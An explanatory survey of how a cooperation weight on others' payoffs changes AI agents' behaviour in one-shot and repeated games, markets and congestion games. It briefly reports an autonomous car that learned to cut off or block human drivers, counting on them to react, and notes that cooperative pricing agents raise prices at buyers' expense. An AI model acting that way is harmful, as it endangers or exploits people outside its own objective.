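# Cooperation and competition among AI agents: adjustable stances, stability and manipulation

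## What it means to set how cooperative an agent is

AI agents, programs that choose actions towards some goal, increasingly interact with one another. Rival shops run pricing software against each other, self-driving cars from different makers merge into the same lane, and assistants bargain on behalf of different users. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from one model serving one user to interactions among many systems whose interests partly conflict. Whoever builds or runs an agent has some choice over how much weight it gives to the results for other parties. An agent's stance is its disposition to favour their interests, ignore them or work against them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to express a stance as a number and work out what happens when that number changes.

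### Two example games

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing only their own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call an action dominant if it is the best reply whatever the others do.

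In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournament of strategies, as *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* recounts. The game is older than the tournament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Defection is dominant, since 5 beats 3 against a cooperator and 1 beats 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would rather have 3.

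In games of this kind, called social dilemmas, each player can gain by defecting, yet all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Willis and colleagues also require the group's total payoff to rise whenever one more player cooperates. The example meets this condition, since the total is 2 with no cooperators, 5 with one and 6 with two.

The other example is a market with what economists call Cournot competition. Two sellers of the same product decide at the same moment how much to bring to market, q1 and q2. The price is then 1 − q1 − q2, neither seller has any costs, and each earns its quantity times the price. Suppose both hold back and bring 1/4. The price is 1/2 and each earns 0.125. Either seller could earn more by switching alone to 3/8, its best reply. The price would fall to 3/8, its own profit would rise to about 0.141, and its rival's would fall to about 0.094. The sellers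 face a temptation similar to the one in the prisoner's dilemma, but quantity varies smoothly, so a change of stance can move them part of the way towards cooperation.

As described, both games are static, meaning that everyone chooses once and has no history to react to. A dynamic game runs over time, and players can respond to past moves or to a changing situation. The market becomes dynamic if the sellers meet every morning and can see yesterday's price. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) write that dynamic models add degrees of cooperation, agents that see only part of the situation, and decisions with delayed consequences. It is then hard to tell from a single move whether an agent is cooperating. The researchers apply "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, which are rules that pick an action in each situation.

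### The cooperation weight and its other units

Take an agent that ranks outcomes by

own payoff + w × other's payoff.

The number w is the cooperation weight. At w = 0 the agent is self-interested. At w = 1 a point for the other player counts as much as a point of its own. Below zero the agent is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to lower the other player's. At w = −1 only the margin between the two scores counts, so 3–3 and 1–1 are both worth zero and 5–0 is the best result available. In the example dilemma, defecting against a cooperator stops being better than cooperating at w = 2/3, where cooperating is worth 3 + (2/3 × 3) = 5 and defecting is also worth 5.

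Most of the literature expresses this weight in other units. Willis and colleagues let players sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its reward and passes on the rest. With two players, each ends up with s times its own reward plus (1 − s) times the other's. Dividing by s doesn't change how a player ranks outcomes, and it gives the weight on the other's reward as w = (1 − s)/s. A weight of 2/3 corresponds to a retained share of 0.6.

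Psychologists express the stance as an angle called social value orientation. In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, Calderone and Oishi (2024) multiply a player's own cost by the cosine of the angle and the other player's cost by the sine, with negative angles for competitive players. Dividing both weights by the cosine gives the player's own cost a weight of 1 and the other player's cost a weight w equal to the tangent of the angle, so a w of 2/3 corresponds to about 34 degrees. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021) use this tangent form directly in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*.

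In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) instead add a multiple α of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. The total includes the player's own payoff, so relative to that payoff, the other player's has weight w = α/(1 + α), and w = 2/3 corresponds to α = 2.

| Cooperation weight w | Retained share s | Angle | Multiple α of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | not available | −45° | not available |
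| 0 | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | about 18° | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | about 34° | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45° | infinite |

Two of these units are also used to measure games. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the example dilemma, it is the defector's gain, 5 − 3, divided by the group's loss, 6 − 5, which is 2. Willis and colleagues' self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation is still dominant, which is a more demanding test. The two measures agree on the example dilemma but can differ in other games. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But in Willis and colleagues' stag hunt, players must give away a third of their rewards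 to make cooperation dominant, because a player who expects defection would otherwise defect too.

The conversions in the table hold for two players only. Willis and colleagues work through a milder dilemma in which defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. Two players can keep 3/4 of their rewards there. When a third player is added and the 3 is split between the two recipients, the share drops to 3/5, although each player still needs a weight w of 1/3 on each of the others. The share falls because there are more players to share with, not because the dilemma is harder. For the same w, angles also change with the number of players when "the other's payoff" is an average over everyone else, as in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023).

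Not every agent with an "angle" has a cooperation weight. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), McKee and colleagues brought social value orientation into the training of agents. They treated the angle as a target for how rewards should divide, and penalised an agent according to how far the actual division missed it. An agent with a 45-degree target is penalised at 0–5 but not at 3–3 or 1–1, so it is trained towards equal division, whereas an agent with w = 1 would much prefer 0–5 to 1–1. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes both that penalty and another method, which projects the rewards onto the target direction. The projection gives a weighted sum, so the tangent rule applies to it.

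Angles measured in people need similar care. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, ask a person to divide money with a stranger in six different ways and compute an angle from the average division. They label anything from 22.45 to 57.15 degrees prosocial, which includes 34 degrees. But the six questions are too coarse to separate many values of w. Anyone with a w between roughly 0.43 and 1 who chose strictly by the formula above would give the same six answers and score about 37 degrees. The scores are repeatable (a correlation of 0.915 between sessions a week apart) but predict play only weakly. Among 100 people who then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239. The link is probably weak partly because cooperation also depends on what a person expects the other player to do.

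### Cooperation with whom

Someone has to decide whose payoff counts as the "other's payoff" in the formula. In the market example, two self-interested sellers end up with a price of 1/3, while two sellers who weigh each other's profit equally with their own hold the price at 1/2. At the higher price, buyers get less of the product, and their surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 2/9 to 1/8. That loss is larger than the sellers' gain. But only the sellers are players in this market, so Apt and Schäfer's calculation of social welfare leaves out the buyers, which makes the high price the social optimum.

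A high w makes an agent cooperative towards whoever appears in its formula, but possibly harmful to everyone else, so a regulator might well want pricing agents to have w = 0 towards each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly lists altruism, the willingness to accept a loss to help others, separately from impartiality, which concerns whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparts than others for irrelevant reasons.

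### Where designers set a stance

A designer can set the weight most directly in the training objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so the weight can be written into that reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) defines one part of an agent's utility as a multiple of its own reward plus a multiple of the others' reward, and w is the second multiple divided by the first. In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their own rewards and then raised the shared portion in steps. The range ran from w = 0.05, where an agent's own reward counted twenty times as much as a co-player's, to w = 1, where the two counted equally.

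A weight in an agent's objective changes only how the agent values outcomes, while a contract transfers rewards between players. Suppose one player defects on a cooperator in the example dilemma. With w = 2/3 in its objective, the defector still receives 5 and the cooperator receives nothing. Under a contract with a retained share of 0.6, the defector keeps 3 and the cooperator receives 2. The incentives are identical, but a self-interested owner might sign the contract because the other side also shares its rewards. The same owner has less reason to build in concern for others, an objection that Willis and colleagues raise against altered rewards in general.

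Written instructions can also set the stance of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had five copies of one model play a game about a Martian settlement, in which players divide their time between personal points and shared infrastructure. Copies instructed to be selfish put about a fifth as much time into the infrastructure as copies instructed to be cooperative (8.3 units against 40.8), and they finished with more than twice the points. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, now several generations old, and the traits in the prompts were deliberately blunt. The instructions do not set the number w, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that such agents' behaviour depends heavily on context and framing, so an estimate from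 one setting may not carry over to another.

A designer can also leave the agent's objective unchanged and choose a rule for responding to others. The best-known rule is tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In a match of 200 moves, the length Axelrod used, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each, as two unconditional cooperators would. Against a player who always defects, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 points to the defector's 1,000, while tit for tat earns 199 to the defector's 204. An owner who cares only about points could reasonably choose tit for tat.

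Tit for tat is an adaptive stance, because how far it favours the other player depends on what that player has done. A fixed stance stays the same whatever happens. Either kind can come from any of the sources above. For example, a designer can train an agent with a weight that rises and falls with its partner's conduct, or write a prompt telling it to be generous until someone cheats. Human stances also change. Panizza and colleagues had people choose how to divide points, then predict the choices of an extremely generous or extremely spiteful agent, then choose again. Participants' choices shifted towards the agent's, and the researchers conclude that this was mainly because of what participants thought others expected of them.

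### Three meanings of stability

Writers on cooperation call an outcome or a stance "stable" when they may be answering quite different questions.

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating alone, and whether that holds depends on the players' stances. In the example dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when both players have w = 0, but it is when both have w = 1, because switching to defection then lowers a player's weighted total from 6 to 5.

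Another question is whether learning settles, since agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose the two self-interested sellers start by bringing nothing, and each day bring the best reply to what the other brought the day before. Their quantities run 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, converging to 1/3. In matching pennies, the same procedure never settles. One player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever has just lost turns its coin over. Apt and Schäfer point out that adding a share of the group total to each player's payoff leaves this game unchanged, since the total is always zero. Changing α therefore cannot make the procedure settle.

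A stance may not survive when designers or selection can replace it, because its survival then depends on the agent's own payoff, without the weight. Two agents with w = 1 cooperate in the dilemma and neither wants to deviate, but an owner who replaces one of them with a self-interested agent earns 5 instead of 3. The cooperative outcome is therefore an equilibrium even though the stance that produces it can be replaced. This problem was studied earlier in biology, where *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, analyzes when cooperation based on reciprocity can gain a foothold among non-cooperators and then resist invasion by other strategies.

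### Manipulation

From here on, manipulating an agent means profiting by changing its stance or by exploiting the stance it already has. The owner who sends a self-interested agent against a cooperative one is exploiting a stance. The self-interested agent earns 5 points by defecting, but it would have earned only 1 against another self-interested agent. The other 4 points come from the cooperative agent's concern for its opponent's welfare. Changing a stance takes more work. An agent might behave well for a while to win an adaptive partner's trust, or persuade a language model to be generous.

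The definition of manipulation includes some conduct that few would object to, because the target doesn't have to lose. If a player coaxes a habitual defector into mutual cooperation, for example, both players profit from the defector's change of stance. Deciding whether a case of manipulation does harm therefore requires a separate test, which compares the target's payoff with what it would have earned otherwise.

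Adaptive agents are not automatically safer than fixed ones, because others can steer an agent that responds to their behaviour. Calderone and Oishi describe earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues in which an autonomous car estimated what a human driver wanted and planned its manoeuvres by predicting how the driver would react to each one. The car sometimes learned to cut the driver off or block the way, relying on the driver to respond.

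## One-shot games: what changes as the weight on others rises

In a static game, nobody can influence an agent by behaving well or badly beforehand. The agent's choice depends only on the payoffs, its cooperation weight w and what it expects the other player to do, so static games are the simplest setting in which to see the effect of changing w. That effect varies greatly between games, and more concern for others doesn't always produce a better result.

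### The prisoner's dilemma at every weight

In the example dilemma, a player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better once w passes 2/3, as the previous section showed. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w passes 1/4. The threshold is lower against a defector because the player loses only 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 4, compared with a loss of 2 and a gain of 3 against a cooperator.

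If both players have the same w, raising it from 0 changes nothing until it reaches 1/4, because defection is still dominant and both players get 1. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant and both get 3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one player cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. The pair's total rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperator is worse off than under mutual defection.

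Nothing in the game determines which player cooperates. Two copies of the same deterministic program would choose the same action, so they would reach neither of these equilibria. If the players can randomise, there is a third equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). At w = 0.3, each player cooperates about 15% of the time and averages 1.4 points. At w = 0.5, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and averages 2.6 points.

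Unequal weights remove the ambiguity but leave the more cooperative player worse off. A self-interested player, with a weight of 0, always defects, and an opponent with a weight above 1/4 cooperates anyway. Raising one player's weight from 0 to 0.3 while the opponent's stays at 0 therefore changes the payoffs from 1 each to 0 for that player and 5 for the opponent.

### A dilemma with two stable outcomes

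Change the payoffs to 4, 3, 2 and 0, in the same order. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Cooperating with a cooperator now costs 1 and gives 3, so it takes a weight of 1/3. Cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives 2, so it takes a weight of 1. Between 1/3 and 1, each player wants to match the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. (One player switching alone from mutual defection leaves the total at 4, so the game narrowly misses the extra condition in Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, under which every additional cooperator must raise the total.)

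The dilemmas differ because of two quantities: the gain from defecting on a cooperator, which researchers often call greed, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, which they often call fear. Let L be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. A player cooperates with a cooperator once w exceeds greed/(L − greed), and with a defector once w exceeds fear/(L − fear). In the first dilemma, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so the threshold for cooperating with a defector is lower, and the middle range has one cooperator and one defector. In the second, greed is 1 and fear is 2, which reverses the order of the thresholds. If greed and fear are equal, there is no middle range. In the previous section's milder dilemma, for example, a cooperator gives up 1 to give the other player 3, and both thresholds are 1/3.

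A moderate weight is also safer for an agent in the second dilemma. With w = 0.5, it defects against a self-interested opponent and gets 2 points, whereas in the first dilemma it would cooperate and get nothing. Two agents with w = 0.5 can get 3 each in the second dilemma, but if each expects the other to defect, they will stay at 2. An agent's weight is therefore not enough to predict whether it will cooperate, even among games that are all called prisoner's dilemmas.

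### The market with two sellers

In the market example, where the price is 1 − q1 − q2, a seller with weight w on its rival's profit maximises

q1(1 − q1 − q2) + w × q2(1 − q1 − q2).

A small increase in q1 changes seller 1's objective by 1 − 2q1 − q2 − w × q2 per unit. The last term is the rival's loss from the lower price, weighted by w. Setting the expression to zero gives the best reply, q1 = (1 − (1 + w)q2)/2. When both sellers have the same weight and sell the same amount, each sells 1/(3 + w).

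| Weight w of both sellers | Quantity each | Price | Profit each | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 0.25 | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Output falls gradually as w rises, with no thresholds. The early increases add the most to the sellers' joint profit. A weight of 0.25 closes about half of the gap between joint profit under self-interest and the highest joint profit possible, and a weight of 0.5 closes about four-fifths. Buyers lose with every increase. They do best when the sellers are so spiteful that they care only about the difference between their profits, because the price then falls to zero.

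Suppose instead that one seller has w = 0.5 and the other has w = 0. Solving the two best replies together gives quantities of 0.2 for the cooperative seller and 0.4 for the self-interested one, and a price of 0.4. Compared with the case where both are self-interested, the cooperative seller's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.08 and the other's rises from 0.111 to 0.16. Their joint profit rises from 0.222 to 0.24.

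Most of the cooperative seller's loss comes from its rival's response. If the rival had kept selling 1/3, the cooperative seller would have cut its output to 1/4 and earned 0.104, only slightly less than before. But the rival's best reply to a smaller competitor is to sell more, which makes the cooperative seller cut back further. With a weight of 1, it would sell nothing and leave its rival a monopoly profit of 0.25. That is the highest joint profit the market allows, but the cooperative seller earns none of it, so its owner would probably object. Later sections cover which weights owners would choose and what happens when sellers meet repeatedly.

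### How much concern a game requires

Apt and Schäfer give a general method for calculating the selfishness level, the smallest multiple α of the group total that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For each way one player could profit by deviating from such an outcome, they divide the player's gain by the group's loss and call this ratio the appeal factor. The largest appeal factor is the smallest α that makes that outcome an equilibrium. If several outcomes share the highest total, the selfishness level is the smallest α that works for any of them, excluding outcomes from which a player could profit by moving to another with the same total.

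In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the group's total by 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. This corresponds to w = 1/3, the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues' self-interest level, which requires cooperation to be dominant, is also 1/2, but it corresponds to w = 1. Between these two weights, mutual defection is an equilibrium too. A designer therefore needs the higher weight unless agents can be counted on to expect cooperation, in which case the lower weight is enough.

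For the two-seller market, Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is infinite, meaning that no finite α can hold the sellers exactly at the joint optimum, where each brings 1/4. If one of them brings 0.01 more, its own profit rises by 0.0024 while the joint profit falls by only 0.0001, an appeal factor of 24. An increase of 0.001 has an appeal factor of 249, and the factor grows without limit as the increase shrinks. Yet the table above shows that w = 0.5, or α = 1, already brings the sellers close to the optimum, so a game can have an infinite selfishness level even when moderate concern for others is nearly enough to reach the optimum.

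The effect of adding players depends on how the benefits of cooperation spread. Apt and Schäfer analyse an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator loses c and gives b to every other player. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as n grows, and they conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute. In terms of w, the required weight is c/(b(n − 1)), the cooperator's loss divided by the others' total gain. This weight also falls as n grows, because each new player adds another beneficiary without increasing the cooperator's loss.

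Apt and Schäfer also analyse a public goods game. Each of n players contributes to a common pot, a central authority multiplies the pot by m, and everyone gets an equal share. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). It rises with n because contributors get back less of what they put in. They note that experimental economists have observed more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher, as the formula predicts.

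The table compares these games with the milder dilemma, in which the others split a gift of fixed size. It assumes that w applies to each of the other players separately and that, under a reward-sharing contract, each player gives the others equal shares of what they pass on.

| Effect of cooperating | w needed with 4, 10 and 100 players | Share of own reward each can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, gives 3 to every other player | 0.11, 0.04, 0.003 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
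| Costs 1, gives 3 in total, split among the others | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.03 |
| Puts 1 into a pot that doubles | 0.33, 0.44, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.02 |

In each of these games, a player loses the same amount by cooperating whatever the others do, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium and a dominant strategy at the same weight. The share can fall while w stays the same because there are more players to share with. Willis and colleagues find that cooperation among many participants can require them to share almost all of their rewards.

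Some of that sharing is wasteful, and Willis and colleagues' more general version of the self-interest level lets each player pass different amounts to different players. For example, players might stand in a circle, where each can cooperate by giving up 1 point to give 3 to the neighbour on its left. If everyone shares equally with everyone, the share they can keep shrinks as the circle grows, as in the table's second row. But if each player passes a quarter of its reward only to the neighbour who can help it, a player who cooperates gives up 0.75 of a point and gets 0.75 back. Everyone can then keep three-quarters of their reward, however large the circle. The equivalent for an agent with a weight in its objective is to care about the players its actions affect.

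### How concern can keep a bad outcome in place

The selfishness level establishes only that some equilibrium is as good as possible, and agents may settle on a different one. Computer scientists describe the range with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, worked out how these ratios change when players care about one another. Their players minimise (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost. When the total is the sum of the players' costs, this α is the same number as w. (It differs from Apt and Schäfer's α, which has no upper limit.)

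In one of their examples, n players choose between two facilities, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. Suppose there are ten players with w = 0.5, and one facility costs 1 while the other costs 20. If everyone uses the expensive facility, each pays 2. A player who switches alone to the cheap one saves 1 but raises the other nine players' combined bill by 2. Weighted by 0.5, that increase cancels the saving, so the player has no reason to switch. Ten players who care about one another can therefore keep paying 20 in total for something they could have for 1, whereas self-interested players would leave the expensive facility if it cost more than 10.

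In this example, everyone using the cheap facility is also an equilibrium, even for self-interested players. The selfishness level is therefore 0, although the game does very badly on the other measure.

A similar thing happens in traffic. Chen and colleagues give an example that, for players with w = 1, amounts to three drivers and six roads. Each car on a main road adds 2 minutes to the time it takes to drive that road, and each car on a side road adds 1 minute. Every driver can take a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road. The short routes don't overlap, so if everyone takes them, each trip lasts 3 minutes and the total is 9 minutes. If everyone takes the long routes, two cars share every main road, so each trip lasts 9 minutes and the total is 27.

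Now suppose all three are on the long routes and one considers switching. Its short route uses a main road that both of the others are on, so its trip would shorten only from 9 minutes to 8. The others would save time on the main roads it left but lose time on the roads it joined, for a combined net loss of 1 minute. A self-interested driver switches, which gives the others good reason to switch too, and the total drops to 9. A driver with w = 1 has no reason to switch, because the total would stay at 27. Drivers who judge each step by its effect on the group don't take the first step towards the better pattern, because it brings the group no immediate benefit.

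Both examples are extreme because Chen and colleagues are looking for worst cases. The figures below apply to whole classes of games, and a rising figure doesn't mean that a typical game in the class gets worse.

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | At w = 0 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion (delays rise linearly with use) | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n players (figures for n = 10) | n/(1 − w) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
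| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each, same options for all | 4/(3 + w) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Caragiannis and colleagues had earlier proved the two congestion formulas for equilibria without randomisation. Chen and colleagues extended the first to wider kinds of equilibrium, and to agents that learn over many rounds and end up doing no worse on average than if they had stuck to any single action. They also allowed the players' weights to differ. For a congestion game that mixes self-interested players with fully altruistic ones, their upper bound is 7, compared with 3 for a uniform population, but they don't show that any game reaches 7.

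Utility games, in which players choose resources and their combined choices determine a total benefit, show a failure that concern for others can't touch. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two players can cover two items between them. The first player can cover either item and earns the same from both. The second can cover item 1 or stay out. If the first covers item 1 and the second stays out, the total benefit is 1. The best arrangement, with a benefit of 2, has the first on item 2 and the second on item 1, but neither player can raise the total by moving alone. They need to move together, and no value of w makes them do that. (In these games the total benefit can exceed the sum of the players' payoffs, so α and w are not exactly the same.)

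The table's last row shows that the worst case can also improve. When each player picks a single resource from the same menu, as when jobs choose among machines, one player's move affects only the resource it leaves and the one it joins. If all the players are fully altruistic, every equilibrium without randomisation is optimal. If half are fully altruistic and half self-interested, the worst case still improves, with a price of anarchy of at most 1.2. The improvement disappears if players randomise. Suppose ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random, and a machine's delay equals the number of players on it. The expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 when each player has its own machine. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, because every machine is an equally good choice when the other players choose at random.

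The best equilibrium tends to improve as w rises. For players with equal weights, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + w), which falls from 2 at w = 0 to 1 at w = 1. In cost-sharing games with ten players, the bound falls from about 2.9 at w = 0 to 2.0 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. The bound reaches 1 because a player who wants the lowest total cost never leaves an outcome that already has it.

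The same caution explains the bad equilibria. A change by one player may affect many others, and an altruist counts those effects, so it finds fewer moves worth making. This helps a group that is already doing well, but it hurts one that is stuck in a bad arrangement. Raising w is therefore safer where agents can coordinate a move, or where someone can start them in a good arrangement.

### Not knowing the other player's weight

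So far each player has been able to work out what the other will do. But an agent that meets a stranger may only be able to guess the stranger's weight. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same formula for w as here. The paper is an unreviewed draft, and parts of it are wrong.

The first problem is Proposition 3.1, which covers players who know each other's weights. Hashidate claims that when fear exceeds greed, a player cooperates for certain if its opponent's weight is low enough. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a weight of at most 1/3 is low enough, so two players with w = 0 would both cooperate, even though defection is dominant for them. Hashidate solves for the probability of cooperation that would make the opponent indifferent between its two actions. For w = 0 the formula gives 2, which isn't a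 probability, and Hashidate rounds it down to 1 without checking whether cooperating is a best reply. The proposition also makes a player's choice depend only on its opponent's weight. When greed exceeds fear, for example, it implies that a self-interested player, who in fact always defects, would cooperate with a sufficiently altruistic opponent.

The analysis of private weights doesn't depend on this mistake. A player that thinks the other will cooperate with probability q compares its expected weighted payoffs and cooperates if its own weight w is high enough. The other player's weight affects this choice only through q. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cutoff for w is (1 + q)/(4 − q), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as q goes from 0 to 1. For 4, 3, 2 and 0, it is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls from 1 to 1/3. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore cooperates in the first dilemma only if q is at most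 2/3, and in the second only if q is at least 2/3.

Expectations must in turn match what players do. Suppose that in the first dilemma weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, and everyone knows this. The only symmetric equilibrium is for players with weights above about 0.44, a little over half of them, to cooperate. Hashidate's more striking result is that in the second dilemma, with weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the same population can either cooperate or defect, even though it correctly knows its own weights. If everyone expects cooperation, the cutoff for cooperating is 1/3 and everyone cooperates. If everyone expects defection, the cutoff is 1 and practically nobody does.

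In this example, though, universal cooperation is more robust than universal defection. If players expect 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% will have weights above the cutoff. If they expect 14%, about 20% will, and repeating the step leads to full cooperation. Universal defection lasts only if nobody expects any cooperation. It could be much harder to escape in a population with more low weights.

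Hashidate also shows that raising the payoff for mutual cooperation lowers the cutoff whenever a player thinks the other might cooperate. As evidence, the draft cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who raised that payoff from 3 to 6 in steps of 1 while keeping the other payoffs at 7, 2 and 1. Cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and then 60%. The increase fits the model, but almost any account in which people respond to the gains from cooperating would predict it, so the experiment is weak support for this one.

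The draft's last major claim is that enough doubt makes a player defect. Hashidate argues that a player who distrusts its own estimate of others' altruism leans towards a more pessimistic one. He states the claim for dilemmas in which greed exceeds fear and derives it from the faulty proposition, but his own cutoff formula implies the reverse there. In the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with w = 0.5 defects if it is sure the other will cooperate and cooperates if it is sure the other will defect, so pessimism makes it more cooperative. Doubt does discourage cooperation where fear exceeds greed. With payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, the same player stops cooperating once it puts the probability that the other will cooperate below two-thirds.

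## Repeated and differential games: what time adds

If the two sellers from the market example meet every morning, a seller can promise to limit its sales as long as its rival does, and threaten to flood the market otherwise. Each day's choices can also change the next day's situation, for example if unsold stock piles up in a shared warehouse. A seller that never learns how much its rival sold can't punish it for selling too much. And a threat only works if the rival believes the seller will still want to carry it out when the time comes.

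Concern for others makes an agent less tempted to betray its partner, but it can make the agent less willing to punish a betrayal. Whether a higher cooperation weight w helps depends on which effect is larger.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor, δ, measures patience. It can also be the probability of another round, in which case the game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9.

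A simple way to sustain cooperation is for both players to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Counting the weight on the other's payoff, a player gets 3(1 + w) in each round of mutual cooperation, 5 in the round when it defects, and 1 + w in every round after that. It keeps cooperating if

3(1 + w) ≥ (1 − δ) × 5 + δ × (1 + w),

which means that δ must be at least (2 − 3w)/(4 − w). The patience needed falls from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.37 at w = 0.2. Concern for the other player helps twice here. It lowers the gain from defecting, and it makes permanent mutual defection look worse, because that outcome hurts both players.

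Above w = 1/4, however, the threat is no longer credible. A player with that much concern would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, as the one-shot analysis showed, so neither player would go through with endless mutual defection. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that strategies must be an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players hope to avoid.

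The players can still use a one-sided punishment, in which a player who defects must cooperate from then on while its partner defects. At w = 0.5, the punished player gets 0 points a round and its partner gets 5, which the punished player values at 2.5. Defecting as well would be worth only 1.5 to the punished player, so it accepts the punishment, and the partner is happy to collect 5. Mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 a round, so a player who defects gains 0.5 once and loses 2 in every later round, which deters defection for any δ of at least 0.2. No punishment can deter defection at a lower δ, because a player can always secure 2.5 a round by cooperating. But one misread move could leave an innocent agent with 0 points in every later round.

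One-sided punishment also requires the players to treat each other differently. If they instead respond to a defection by switching to the equilibrium in which both randomise, the patience needed to sustain cooperation is (1 + w)/(4 − w), which rises from 0.33 at w = 0.25 to 0.43 at w = 0.5. With a patience of 0.4, two agents with w = 0.25 can keep cooperating and get 3 points a round, while two agents with w = 0.5, who care more about each other, drop to the randomised equilibrium and average 2.6.

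A short punishment can avoid this problem. Suppose both players defect for one round after a betrayal and then return to cooperation, but repeat the punishment round if either fails to defect. At w = 0.5, this works for any δ of at least 1/3. The players don't enjoy the punishment round, but completing it is the only way back to cooperation.

The same idea lets a cooperative agent restrain a self-interested one. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 meets one with w = 0, and two rounds of mutual defection follow any betrayal. The cooperative agent will carry out the punishment if δ is at least 0.58, and the self-interested agent is deterred if δ is at least 0.62. Two self-interested agents would need a δ of only 0.5. At any level of patience, the mismatched pair also has an equilibrium in which the self-interested agent always defects and the cooperative agent always cooperates.

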